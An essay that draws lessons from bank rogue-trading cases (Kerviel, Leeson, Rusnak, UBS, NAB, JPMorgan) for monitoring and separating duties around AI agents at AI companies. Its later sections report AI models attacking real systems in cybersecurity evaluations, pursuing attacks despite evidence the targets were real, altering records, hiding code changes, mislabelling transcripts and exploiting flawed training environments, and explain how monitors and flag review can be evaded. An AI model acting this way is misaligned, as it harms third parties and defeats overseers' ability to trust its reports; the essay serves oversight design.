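Early in 2001 she and her successor obtained the spreadsheet and found that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their figures from his computer, bypassing Reuters. Allfirst switched to a safer method only in October 2001, fourteen months after she had noticed the problem. Nobody checked whether Rusnak had changed any past prices. Internal auditors were reassured because his current prices matched an independent source, but experts from AIB later found that he had manipulated earlier ones and seemed to have stopped around the time she got the spreadsheet.

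The staff who were meant to check Rusnak also had reason to fear him. He berated the back office and, according to documents from the time, threatened to have its employees fired. The back-office staff believed management favoured the traders, who earned the money. When the head of the back office collected e-mails about Rusnak's behaviour, the treasurer called a meeting and asked everyone to treat each other with respect. An employee in that position may find it easier to accept a trader's argument than to phone Tokyo at three in the morning.

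### The assistant at Société Générale

Société Générale had gone further than Allfirst in separating its offices, since its trading assistants belonged to the operations division. But the assistant assigned to Kerviel spent his working days recording Kerviel's trades, and the bank's inspectors found that he had entered almost 15% of the fictitious ones.

Kerviel had also entered seven unusually large provisions, which are corrections to the value that the bank's software puts on a trader's positions. Provisions normally came to a few hundred thousand euros. Each of these was over €50 million, and one, on 10 January 2008, was €1.5 billion. By custom, only assistants made such entries, but the software did not stop traders from making them.

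The bank also let Kerviel approve his own results. His direct manager resigned in January 2007 and the bank did not replace him until April. In March, Kerviel himself validated the monthly earnings of his main trading account. By the end of that month he had built up a hidden position of €5.5 billion in futures.

The inspectors suspected that the assistant had knowingly helped. Their main evidence, besides the entries, was an e-mail he sent to Kerviel on 31 December 2007 with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513". The figure was close to the €1,487 million of hidden profit they later reconstructed, and they argued that nobody could have arrived at it without knowing about the fictitious trades. The Irish Times' *Kerviel in court over Socgen trading case* reports that the assistant attended a court hearing during the criminal investigation. But he was cleared at the end of August 2009,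 and Kerviel alone faced trial, according to a news story reposted by Transparency International BiH as *Trader faces trial over alleged 7B fraud* (2009). The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010) convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data, and the Cour d’appel de Paris (2012) upheld the conviction.

The control failed even if the assistant was innocent, because an assistant who enters whatever a trader asks for provides no check. His involvement also makes the entries look more trustworthy to everyone else. The inspectors noted that other departments took their questions about a trader to the assistant first, so Kerviel's explanations could reach them through someone who appeared independent.

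### Leave as separation over time

Mandatory leave requires people in sensitive jobs to stay away from work for a continuous period while somebody else takes over their duties. This temporarily separates them from the record, even if they have access to it for the rest of the year. It is useful against rogue trading because the trader has to keep maintaining the concealment. Kerviel had to keep replacing his fictitious trades, and a substitute who found one would not have known how to explain it to the back office.

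Kerviel was reluctant to take holidays. The manager two levels above him raised this formally four times, in February and November 2007 and in his annual appraisals for 2006 and 2007. Kerviel repeatedly cited his father's death, and the manager accepted the explanation. That was a humane response to an employee who might have been grieving. It is also a good reason to make leave automatic, with the system suspending everyone's access for the same number of days, so that no manager has to judge whether a bereaved colleague is telling the truth.

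People on leave also have to lose access to their systems. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group noted that Allfirst let Rusnak trade on vacation, which defeated the purpose of the leave. The substitute also has to be able to explain the absent person's records. In January 1995 SIMEX asked Barings' Singapore office why it could not explain a margin problem in account 88888 while Leeson was away. His absence had exposed the problem, but the office did not follow it up.

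An AI company's most direct equivalent is to suspend an employee's credentials for a week or two and hand their agents to a colleague. The colleague should be able to tell from the written approvals what each agent is for. They would probably find the forgotten agent that keeps repairing tests after its project has ended, because they would look for the project and see that it no longer exists. The company can also stop an agent and have somebody else restart it from its approved instructions and permissions. If the agent can no longer do its job, it may have been relying on access that nobody had approved.

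### Dividing duties around AI agents

Four duties matter most when a company runs agents internally: starting them, granting them credentials and computing power, keeping their logs, and reviewing warnings from monitors. The table shows what can go wrong when the person who starts an agent also has one of the other duties.

| Other duty | Closest duty in a bank | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|
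| Granting credentials and computing power | Setting limits and releasing cash | Give the agent more access than anyone approved |
| Keeping the logs | Recording and settling trades | Leave a run out, or change the record of what it did |
| Reviewing warnings | Checking positions and profits | Dismiss a warning about their own agent |

If a company can separate only one of these, it should be the logs, because someone who controls the logs can hide that they gave their own agent too much access or dismissed a warning about it. If others keep the logs, both actions stay on record.

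The banking cases suggest how such a separation could fail. Suppose an engineer builds a company's internal agent platform, uses it every day, and also maintains the dashboard that the security team watches. He asks a colleague to exclude runs marked "test" because they clutter the screen. The request is reasonable, but from then on the security team can't see anything he marks as a test, much as London's daily reports left out account 88888. The people who read a report should therefore be the ones who approve what it leaves out. They should also see how many runs an exclusion covers, so that they notice if the number of tests suddenly triples.

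A security team that receives its logs through the engineer's own computer would be in the same position as Allfirst's middle and back offices. The logs should go directly from the system that runs the model to the team that reviews them. Anthropic's move of internal agents onto centrally managed infrastructure makes this easier, as long as the people who manage the infrastructure aren't also the main ones running unusual experiments on it.

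Companies may also put a security specialist inside each research team, which helps the specialist learn what normal work looks like. Kerviel's assistant had that knowledge too, and a specialist who depends on one research leader for daily tasks and good relations may likewise end up working as that leader's assistant, even if they formally report to someone else. Moving specialists between teams every few months would lose some of their knowledge, but someone new would then look at each team's work.

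### When the reviewer is a copy of the agent

AI companies increasingly use models to review the work of other models, and sometimes the reviewer is a copy of the model it reviews. The company can divide the duties by giving the copy separate credentials and no power to change the log. But dividing duties between people also relies on their having different knowledge, different interests and something to lose by joining in a fraud. Two copies of a model have the same training and are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

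Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of the runs that exceed their scope. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, independently of the first, both will miss only about 1%. If the second is a copy of the first and fails on exactly the same runs, the pair will still miss 10%. The miss rate for real copies will fall somewhere in between, since they can have different instructions and see different information. Copies might also excuse the same misconduct without communicating, whereas two employees usually have to agree on a fraud, and either could report the other.

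Some evidence supports using copies of a model to review its actions. In the simulations of the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 often carried out attacks that it identified as harmful to real people when questioned directly. A copy that only has to judge the action may therefore catch one that the acting copy wrongly justified. The copy is useful for a first review but poorly suited to the final one, so a company can add a reviewing model from another developer and have people read a sample of the runs that the copy approved. It can also mix in past runs known to have exceeded their scope and count how many the copy misses.

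### When the agent can edit the code that records it

Coding agents can work on any of the software a company runs on, including its logging software. Suppose a team asks an agent to make a slow service faster. The agent finds that writing detailed logs takes up a fifth of the running time, so it cuts them to a one-line summary. The tests pass and the service is faster. The agent has also reduced the evidence of its own later work, though no one intended to hide anything.

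The agent here has Leeson's combination of powers, though nothing like his motives. The simplest remedy is to keep the logging code out of its reach. If the agent's job is to maintain this code, it can propose changes, but someone outside the team that runs the agent should approve them. The old logging code should keep running until a change is approved, and a separate system should record the change. Anthropic's automated review of changes to infrastructure code before they take effect is a step in this direction, but the two hard cases combine if a copy of the same model does the reviewing.

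Somebody must still administer the logging system, and that person could tamper with it. A developer can guard against this by making sure the administrator cannot start agents and by keeping a second copy of the logs in a department with a different boss. Hiding a run would then take two people who have little reason to help each other. This is better than adding a supervisor for the administrator, because the supervisor would then have to be trusted instead.

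### The cost in time and staff

*Not Just One Man* reports that Barings' managers objected to the 1994 audit on the grounds that Singapore did not have enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, even one who also handled some compliance. They may have been right about the workload, but none of the four duties that the auditors wanted to take from Leeson needed a full-time replacement. Another manager in the region could have signed the cheques and the reconciliations.

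The objection has more force at an AI company because research moves faster than cheque-signing. If a laboratory starts 600 agent runs a day and a second person spends five minutes approving each one, approvals take 50 hours a day. Researchers would have to wait, and some would share logins to avoid waiting, which would make the records worse. Approving every run separately is therefore a bad design for most work.

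Separate logging, by contrast, adds almost no delay to a run once it is in place. A company can also approve common kinds of run in advance, with fixed tools and permissions, and require a second person only for exceptions such as reduced safeguards, new credentials, open internet access or a change to the logging. If 2% of the 600 runs are exceptions, the same five-minute approval takes a total of one hour a day. Researchers may stretch the standard categories to avoid asking, so someone outside the research team should occasionally check what the pre-approved runs are doing.

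Small teams can get independent review from outside. Two research groups can review each other's warnings, although they may become lenient if each expects the favour back. A start-up with two engineers can send its logs to an account that neither can edit and pay an outside accountant or security firm to review them every month. This would catch one engineer acting alone, but it would be much less effective if both agreed to mislabel the same run.

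## Alerts closed on the trader's own explanation

Société Générale's control staff questioned Kerviel's trades dozens of times in the year before the bank discovered the fraud. They usually asked Kerviel or his assistant what had happened and closed the matter when the odd trade disappeared. Dividing the work among separate offices let other staff notice false trades, but this achieved little as long as they relied on the trader to explain them. An AI company faces the same problem whenever a monitor (software that reads records of model use) flags a suspicious run and somebody has to decide whether it matters.

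### Why cancelling a trade defeated the checks

Kerviel used three techniques. He entered 947 fictitious trades to offset positions he still held, and another 115 to hide results he had already made. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 Solarworld shares at €63 and selling them at €53, creating a false loss of €22.7 million to hide a real gain. The third technique used false provisions instead of trades, a type of entry that assistants normally made. Société Générale's inspectors found at least nine. One, entered on 8 November 2007, reduced his apparent earnings by €527.9 million and was gone the next day.

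The inspectors' breakdown of the 947 trades shows how Kerviel kept the back office from confirming them in time. Only two had an outside bank as the counterparty. In 743, the counterparty field was blank or held a placeholder such as "pending". These trades counted in the front-office system, where the bank calculated its risk, but did not pass into the back office's system. In the other 202, the counterparty was a company within the group, nearly always a subsidiary called ClickOptions. The bank did not confirm internal trades and compared its books with the subsidiary's only once a month.

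He also gave many trades a start date weeks away. Banks customarily confirm such trades only a few days before money or shares change hands, and he cancelled his before confirmation was due. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he removed them before each check.

Each check therefore covered only the trades that still existed when it ran. Anyone who noticed a problem earlier was responsible for getting the record corrected, and cancelling the trade did that. The bank had no control for reviewing cancelled or modified trades, although the inspectors thought one would probably have exposed the fraud. Honest traders also cancel trades, and the inspectors accepted that a few of the 358 futures trades with a blank counterparty may have been real booking errors that Kerviel was right to cancel.

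### The 74 alerts

The inspectors reviewed the bank's e-mails for alerts, which they defined as any exchange in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74. They judged that 39 were directly linked to the fraud, and that 25 were indirectly linked, because the anomaly came from a large group of transactions that included some fraudulent ones. They could not establish a link for the other 10.

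| Control | Alerts | Direct link | Indirect link | No established link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | 2 | 18 | 5 |
| Front-office records against the accounts | 13 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Front-office records against the back office's | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Review of accounting balances | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Checks on newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Trades between group companies | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
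| Settlement, including options with ClickOptions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk that a counterparty fails to pay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank's records against the clearing broker's | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Commissions paid to brokers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital requirement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 39 | 25 | 10 |

*Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, a Risk.net article on Société Générale's interim findings of February 2008, gave a higher figure of 93, but the alerts listed in those findings add up to 75. The figure of 39 may also be slightly too high. It includes a July 2007 alert about a suspicious way of booking a trade, which the inspectors could not connect to Kerviel's fraudulent position.

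Some of the alerts look obvious now. In May 2007 a middle-office employee noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June accountants compared the bank's books with those of ClickOptions and found that earnings differed by €1.1 billion on one set of trades and €0.5 billion on another. The accountants accepted the operations division's explanation that somebody had entered the wrong counterparty, and did not tell their superiors. In December Kerviel set off an alert by asking why his brokerage commissions were so high. The operations staff were also surprised at the amount, but their task was to check that it matched the invoices.

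The longest exchange began in April 2007, when staff could not explain a €95 million difference between the front office's figures and the accounts. Three futures trades with a "pending" counterparty accounted for €88 million of it. Kerviel blamed client products that had expired early. In May, after staff asked for proof, he forwarded two forged e-mails to one of the employees. The inspectors later saw nothing wrong with how either message looked. They identified the forgeries partly by searching the bank's e-mail archive, which had no record that Kerviel had received them. Careful reading would probably not have exposed the e-mails, but searching the archive at the time would have raised doubts about them.

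In July the middle office tried the assistant, who asked Kerviel and passed on his explanation unchanged.

### Staff mostly followed the rules

The inspectors found only three cases in which control staff had departed from a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. The staff otherwise followed the rules, which did not require them to check Kerviel's answers or report large anomalies to a superior, and they rarely did either on their own initiative. In April and May 2007 the middle office did tell the managers two and three levels above Kerviel that his explanations did not fit together, but neither manager reacted.

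This finding places more blame on whoever wrote the procedures than on the control staff. That seems fair, given that trading volumes had doubled in a year and the middle office was short-staffed throughout 2007. The inspectors also had the advantage of knowing who was guilty. They counted only the alerts about Kerviel, so their figures do not show how far he stood out from other traders, who must also have produced plenty of pending trades and odd balances.

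### Twelve days in January 2008

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his €1.5 billion of gains behind eight forwards supposedly agreed with ClickOptions. On 2 and 3 January he used a forged summary of the terms to get staff to change the counterparty to a small outside broker. Because the broker was outside the bank, the trades then entered the bank's daily estimate of what it could lose if a counterparty failed to pay.

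On 7 January the estimate for the broker came to €2.3 billion. The risk department suspected an error and passed the alert to a front-office support team the next day without mentioning the amount. An employee there asked Kerviel about it. He replied that "this materializes the give up of puts made late" and that he would rebook the trades soon. She later admitted that she had not understood him. On 9 January a colleague asked him twice to sort the problem out, and that evening Kerviel wrote that he had cancelled the trades. The alert disappeared from the risk department's dashboard, and on 10 January the department considered the matter closed, although nobody had contacted the broker.

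**15 January.** The back office had sent a copy of its data to the accounting department on 8 January, the day before Kerviel cancelled the trades. Accountants used this copy to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold, and found that the eight forwards added about €3 billion to the total on which the requirement was based. The support team forwarded Kerviel's e-mails to them and said he had cancelled the trades. But the accountants still had to decide how to treat the trades in the year-end figures. When one of them asked what had replaced the trades, Kerviel sent an explanation that did not answer the question. The accountant could not follow it and told a manager.

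**16 January.** Another accountant wrote to the operations division that the values were "hyper significant" and asked it to investigate. He received a reply nine minutes later that everything was fine. He later described his e-mail as "an excess of zealousness", because a middle-office team had already checked the trades. That team reported receiving the confirmations, but it was relying on terms Kerviel had forged.

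On 17 January, Kerviel learned at a meeting with the accountants that the figure was so high because the broker had no agreement with the bank to post deposits against losses (a collateral agreement). He then said that his real counterparty was a different bank, which cut the figure to about €390 million. Staff asked him for a signed contract or another legally binding document.

On 18 January, the accountants warned the trading division by phone, which no standard procedure required. An employee there was surprised that the trades were so large and that the counterparty was a broker. He pressed Kerviel in person and received another forged e-mail. At a meeting that evening, a manager proposed phoning the second bank the next day. According to Société Générale's interim account, he knew the contact there personally. The call on Saturday 19 January established that the trades were fictitious.

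Meanwhile, Kerviel had been building his last and largest position, worth €49 billion. It would almost certainly have been smaller if somebody had phoned the broker on 8 January. The discovery also took some luck, because Kerviel had picked a counterparty without a collateral agreement and the accountants' copy of the data predated his cancellation.

### Illustration: 39 chances to catch a fraud

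Suppose that each of the 39 directly linked alerts had a 10% chance of leading somebody to check Kerviel's answer against a source he did not control. If these chances were independent, the probability of at least one such check would be 98.4% (1 − 0.9³⁹), and the first would probably have come long before January 2008. In fact the first 38 alerts passed without one, which had a probability of only 1.8% (0.9³⁸) on these assumptions.

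The failures were therefore probably correlated. But the 10% is invented, and a much lower figure would make bad luck a reasonable explanation. If each alert had a 2% chance of being examined, the first 38 would all go unexamined 46% of the time. The better evidence for correlation is that the inspectors explained the failure of one control after another in much the same way, saying that staff followed a procedure that did not require them to verify the answer. If that is right, the bank had closer to one chance to catch the trader than 39. Another alert of the same kind would have added very little, while a rule about what counts as an answer would have improved every alert.

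### Illustration: a million agent sessions a week

Suppose an AI company's agents run a million sessions a week, of which 20 are unsanctioned. A monitor catches 90% of the unsanctioned sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It produces 18 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, they take about 170 hours to review, a full week's work for slightly more than four people.

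When fewer than one flag in fifty is real, a reviewer who closes every flag as harmless without opening it will be right more than 98% of the time. Most days this habit does no harm, and it is easy to see how sensible people at Société Générale fell into it. Telling reviewers to be vigilant is unlikely to help much when real flags are so rare.

Suppose a second filter cuts the flags to 50, including 15 of the 18 true ones. In the same 170 hours, reviewers could then spend more than three hours on each flag, enough to phone people and compare records. But the filter would discard three real cases without anyone seeing them, and checking a random 100 of the 968 discarded flags would give only about a 28% chance of finding any of the three. Mixing known past cases into the flags before filtering, as with a reviewing copy of a model, would show more reliably how much the filter misses.

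### What AI laboratories have published about reviewing flags

Anthropic has described an arrangement of this kind. Its monitors check internal traffic after the event, covering all of one kind of agent output but well under 1% of some other traffic. A second stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

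Reviewers at Anthropic have also closed flags too easily. In spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded the model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged these environments, but a person had to rule on each flag. The company reported in August that reviewers had in some cases dismissed flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These flags concerned training material, so they are not direct evidence about unsanctioned use, but reviewing alerts about unsanctioned use involves much the same work.

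Other cases never produced a flag to review. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had some 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the biology classifiers. The Next Web reports that a software setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nothing reached a reviewer. A company that counts only its open flags would have missed the problem.

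For its own cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic has added a classifier that acts before anyone reviews the flag. If a model tries to break out of its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The reviewer can take as long as necessary because the agent has already stopped. A false alarm wastes a test run, which is acceptable in an evaluation but more annoying when an agent is halfway through a researcher's experiment.

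Large searches of old records need automated review as well. Anthropic's widened search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Reading them at ten minutes each would have taken one person more than 700 years of full-time work, so the company had little choice but to have Claude review them.

### Checking the answer with somebody else

The most useful rule from the Kerviel case is that nobody may close a flag on the word of the person or agent it concerns. The reviewer can ask them, since they often know the answer, but must confirm it elsewhere. If an engineer says that a manager approved the run, the reviewer asks the manager, using contact details from the company directory, not the engineer's message. If an agent logs that it had permission to use a database, the reviewer asks the database's owner. Reviewers also cannot rely on outsiders to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world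 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during evaluations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them.

That first account, from 30 July, also shows how easily investigators can accept an agent's explanation too early. The models had often written in their reasoning that they were inside a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems because they believed this. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and given it clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on with the attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief explained less of its behaviour than Anthropic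 had first thought.

In the same investigation, researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the model's tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. This suggests an easy check for reviewers, human or AI, who could look at what an agent did before reading why it did it. This matters for automated review too, because Anthropic found that an agent's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor.

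An agent's explanation can also be sincere but wrong. SecurityWeek reports that in the fourth incident, from January 2026, the model consistently said afterwards that it believed its actions were sanctioned. Asking it again could not settle whether they were, because that depended on what Anthropic and its partner had approved.

### Putting one owner's alerts together

Kerviel varied his fictitious trades partly to avoid dealing with the same control staff too often, but this only partly worked. Between January and October 2007, one middle-office employee raised six of the 39 directly linked alerts, all about trades with a pending counterparty. Each time, the employee dealt only with the trades in question. A list of every alert on Kerviel's trades, across all departments, would have shown that his paperwork kept going wrong in different ways.

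An AI company can group its flags by the person who owns the run, and also by project and credential, since one person's agents may run under several accounts. If 1,000 false alarms a week fell at random on 2,000 owners, only three or four owners would get four or more, so a reviewer could look at all of them. Real false alarms do not fall at random, because someone who tests security software will set off monitors all day. The company should compare that person with others who do the same work. Otherwise security testers will fill the reviewers' list every week, and the reviewers will learn to ignore it.

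### Keeping what somebody deleted

Société Générale closed the alert when the trade was cancelled, but the cancellation should have prompted the bank to ask why the trade had existed. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, a Risk.net article, notes that the bank later began to highlight modified and cancelled trades, although by May 2008 it had not extended this to all its fixed-income business.

Deletion deserves the same attention in records of agent activity. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid code changes and mislabelled transcripts. Agents constantly delete files for good reasons, so a monitor that flagged every deletion would produce more alerts than reviewers could check. It makes more sense to look for deletions that follow a flag or a question, or that affect the log of a run somebody has already queried.

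The company should also save a copy of the relevant records as soon as a monitor raises a flag, in a place where the run's owner cannot change it. The accountants had such a copy only by accident. If the run is no longer in the live system when the reviewer checks, the flag should stay open until the reviewer has read the saved copy.

### Writing down why the flag was closed

For each closed flag, the reviewer should record the question, the answer, who gave it and what independent evidence supports it. A record of Kerviel's January alert might have read as follows:

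- Question: why could the bank lose €2.3 billion to a small broker?
- Answer: the trader has cancelled the trades.
- Source: the trader.
- Independent evidence: none.

Anyone reading this on 10 January would have seen that the question was still open, but the support team passed the matter on as solved. Five days later it sent the same e-mails to the accountants as if they were evidence. The middle office's report of confirmations also came from Kerviel. By 16 January three departments appeared to agree with him, but all three were relying on what he had said or forged. Naming the original source on every record keeps reviewers from mistaking one person's claims for independent confirmation by several departments.

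The form also needs an option for "I do not understand the explanation", and choosing it should send the flag to someone more senior. The first employee to ask Kerviel about the eight forwards did not understand his reply, and the alert was closed two days later. The accountant who had the same trouble on 15 January told a manager, and the questions continued until the bank found the fraud. People are often embarrassed to admit that they do not understand, particularly to a successful trader or a senior researcher, so it helps to present the option as a normal answer.

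A second person should reopen a random sample of closed flags each month and try to reach the same conclusion from the record alone. This check would also catch a reviewer who has started closing every flag.

### Suspecting the wrong person

After discovering the fraud, the bank looked for other traders who had used Kerviel's methods or showed similar warning signs, such as taking little holiday. It identified 315 people who warranted a closer look. Inspectors interviewed the front-office staff concerned, their managers and support staff, and checked the trades. They found no other fraud of the same kind. The bank had good reason to search after such a loss, but several hundred people had to account for themselves because they resembled Kerviel in some respect.

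An early task force at the bank had also identified seven cases in which Kerviel seemed to have accessed computer systems without authorisation. Société Générale's inspectors could not substantiate any of them and concluded that the task force had misread the data. The mistake did Kerviel little harm because he was guilty of other misconduct, but an innocent employee could have lost their job over a similar one. The trading assistant came closer to that kind of harm, since the bank made its suspicion of him public more than a year before he was cleared.

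AI monitoring would produce such suspicions far more often. In the illustration above, a company with 2,000 employees would get 1,000 false flags a week, or 26 per employee each year. If every flag felt like an accusation, staff would avoid unusual but legitimate work, and some would move it to tools the company cannot see. Reviewers should therefore first check the records and ask the people who approved the run, which can close many flags without the run's owner having to defend themselves. If a reviewer still needs to ask the owner, a neutral question such as "which project was this run for?" is enough. The owner should be able to see the recorded reason for closing the flag and correct it if it is wrong.

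Grouping flags by owner makes this harder, because a history of false alarms can look like a record of misconduct. A company can limit the damage by showing these histories only to reviewers, keeping them out of performance reviews, and deleting cleared flags from them after a year or so.

Pausing an agent needs less evidence than suspending a person. The company loses some working time if the flag is false, but no one's reputation suffers as long as colleagues see pauses as routine. A reviewer can stop the agent and save its records before finding out whether anyone did anything wrong.

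## Limits that were breached, raised or waived

Most alerts turn out to be nothing, and a reviewer has to work out which ones matter. A breached limit needs a different response, because the organisation has already decided where permission is needed. If a desk may hold $50 million overnight and its position reaches $60 million, somebody has to decide whether to allow it, even if nothing about it looks suspicious.

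When a trader holds a $60 million position against a $50 million limit, the person responsible for the limit has four options. They can make the trader sell $10 million, grant and record an exception for this position until a set date, raise the limit to at least $60 million, or ignore the breach. The position stays at $60 million in the last three cases, so a later reviewer can tell whether it was permitted or ignored only if somebody recorded the decision.

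### Four breaches at UBS

Shortly after Adoboli's desk joined a new division of UBS in April 2011, the bank set the desk's limits at $50 million overnight and $100 million during the day. According to the UBS notice that the FCA now publishes, the desk breached them four times between 23 June and 15 July, and each breach was reported to front-office managers.

On one of these occasions Adoboli told his manager in New York that he had made $6 million on a position of more than $200 million, at least twice what the desk could hold even during the day. According to *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), a summary by the Swiss regulator FINMA, the manager first congratulated him and only later mentioned that he needed permission. The British notice adds, in the manager's favour, that he told the desk who could give permission and informed his own supervisor. The manager clearly knew the rule,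 but the breach had no consequence beyond a reminder.

Another time, Adoboli asked a supervisor for permission to exceed his overnight limit, as an honest trader would. On the other two occasions, managers took no specific action, and nobody looked closely into why the breaches happened.

A proper inquiry into a $200 million position would at least have had someone check the trading records in June or July, when many of the losses may not yet have happened. It might not have found everything, because UBS measured positions from entries that Adoboli could falsify. The reported breaches were only those he had failed, or not bothered, to hide. Kerviel's desk also had a limit, yet he built a €49 billion position. A lack of reported breaches is therefore weak evidence that a trader has obeyed his limits, but a reported breach gives the bank a rare chance to examine what he is doing.

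### How National Australia Bank approved its own breaches

The four currency-options traders at NAB broke their limits so often that approval became routine. According to the Risk.net article *NAB publishes report on options losses*, PwC found that breaches had gone on for two years and that managers had approved them without telling the chief executive. Skeers (2004), in *Australia's largest bank shaken by speculative trading losses*, puts the number of breaches at about 800 and reports that the joint head of foreign exchange authorised every one and nobody investigated any. That article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site, which is openly hostile to banks, but the count fits the other accounts of PwC's findings.

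Investigating each of 800 breaches for ten minutes would have taken about 133 hours, or more than three weeks of one person's work, and a manager could reasonably refuse to spend that time. But when a desk breaks a limit hundreds of times, the limit either is too low for the business or has no effect on the traders, and someone more senior should have decided which was true long before the 800th approval.

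The Australian regulator, APRA, found that National Australia Bank (NAB) had no formal policy for handling limit breaches and that it was unclear who could force a desk to reduce its risk, according to *NAB releases Apra report*. A risk officer could therefore report a breach accurately without knowing who had the authority to act on it.

Managers also had an excuse for disbelieving the figures. *Learning lessons from NAB*, a Risk.net commentary, says the bank could not measure the desk's value at risk reliably, but still calls the breaches a "huge, glaring sign" of trouble. NAB let the desk carry on, even though the software could have been understating the risk as easily as overstating it. The cautious course is to hold the desk to a smaller position until the bank fixes the measurement.

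APRA had seen weaknesses in the system well before the fictitious trades. The Australian House of Representatives' *Review of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority* (2004) records the chronology that APRA's chairman, John Laker, gave a parliamentary committee in May of that year. APRA's specialists visited the bank in mid-2002. In January 2003 APRA sent its findings to the head of risk, copied the chairman of the board, and met "a fair degree of resistance". The bank's chairman did not show the letter to the other directors, for reasons APRA still did not fully understand. APRA returned a few months later, decided the bank had done too little, and required it to review its limits by a set date. The fictitious trading took place some months after that.

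Laker told the committee that NAB's elaborate structure of controls and committees did not work under pressure. He had an interest in showing that APRA had warned the bank, but he also drew a lesson for his own agency, which had begun meeting boards in person more often. The simplest version of that lesson is to send a serious warning about limits to every member of the body that can act on it, so that no single recipient can withhold it from the others.

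The junior staff who exposed the losses had much less authority. Greg Ansley of The New Zealand Herald, writing that same month, before the inquiries, described a foreign exchange trader who became suspicious of a group of colleagues and told his superior on a Monday night in January 2004. The warning reached the chief executive, Frank Cicutto, almost at once, and staff worked through the night to trace the trades. They found losses of up to A$180 million, half the eventual total. So the bank could pass bad news upwards within hours. The difference may be that the trader reported people who seemed to be doing something wrong, whereas a breach that a manager had already approved seemed settled.

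APRA kept the desk closed and gave the bank until 30 April to produce a formal policy on risk limits, according to *Report damns NAB's internal controls while regulator demands changes*, another Risk.net article. APRA also withdrew its approval of the bank's own risk models and raised the bank's capital requirement. Laker explained that APRA could lower the requirement once the bank had dealt with APRA's concerns. That is a sensible way to change a limit, because the condition for the change is known in advance and the firm under the limit does not decide when that condition has been met.

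### JPMorgan in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 its London traders, one of whom rivals nicknamed the "London Whale", lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012.

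In January the CIO's trades helped push the bank over its overall value-at-risk limit of $125 million. The breach was escalated to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who approved a temporary increase to $140 million. This procedure was better than anything at UBS or NAB, because a named person with the authority to do so had approved a specific figure for a limited time.

The CIO then adopted a new risk model, which took effect at the end of January and cut the CIO's own value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, well below its limit of $95 million. The traders had not sold anything to achieve this. Over the first quarter, the net amount of debt covered by the contracts in their portfolio roughly tripled, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

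An analyst in the CIO had developed the model, and staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets. JPMorgan's task force later found a mistake in one formula. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet calculated 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. This halved every measured movement, which made the portfolio look safer. The bank returned to its old model in May.

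Another of the bank's risk measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The CIO's senior market risk officer dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was close to the final loss, though partly by chance, because the measure estimated what the portfolio might lose in a very bad year, not the expected result. On 23 March the head of the CIO, Ina Drew, finally ordered the traders to stop trading.

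Managers received reports showing the size of the portfolio and the breaches, so this was not rogue trading. The subcommittee did find that traders had concealed part of the losses by the way they valued their holdings, but managers would have learned little from a better monitor that they did not already know.

The case shows where sanctioned activity ends. Dimon's temporary increase was sanctioned, even if it was unwise. The breaches that managers left alone exceeded the approved scope, but the traders' superiors knew about them, so it would be unfair to treat the traders like Leeson. The new model is the hardest part to classify. Once the bank approved it, the portfolio was within its limit on paper, though the risk had not fallen. An investigator who compared only the current figure with the current limit would have found nothing wrong.

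### Permission prompts and spending caps

AI companies set many small limits on agents. A coding agent may have to ask its user before it deletes a file or contacts a new website, and the user can refuse, allow the action once, or allow all such actions from then on. The last choice raises the limit, but it takes a single click, the same as granting a one-time exception.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), on a new setting for its coding agent, reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Many of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless, but Anthropic gave fatigue from constant approvals as a reason for the change. In the new setting, a classifier judges many actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's test on real cases of agents going further than their users wanted, the classifier missed 17%. That may still be better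 than the judgment of a user tired of approving prompts, whose position resembles that of the NAB manager who gave hundreds of approvals.

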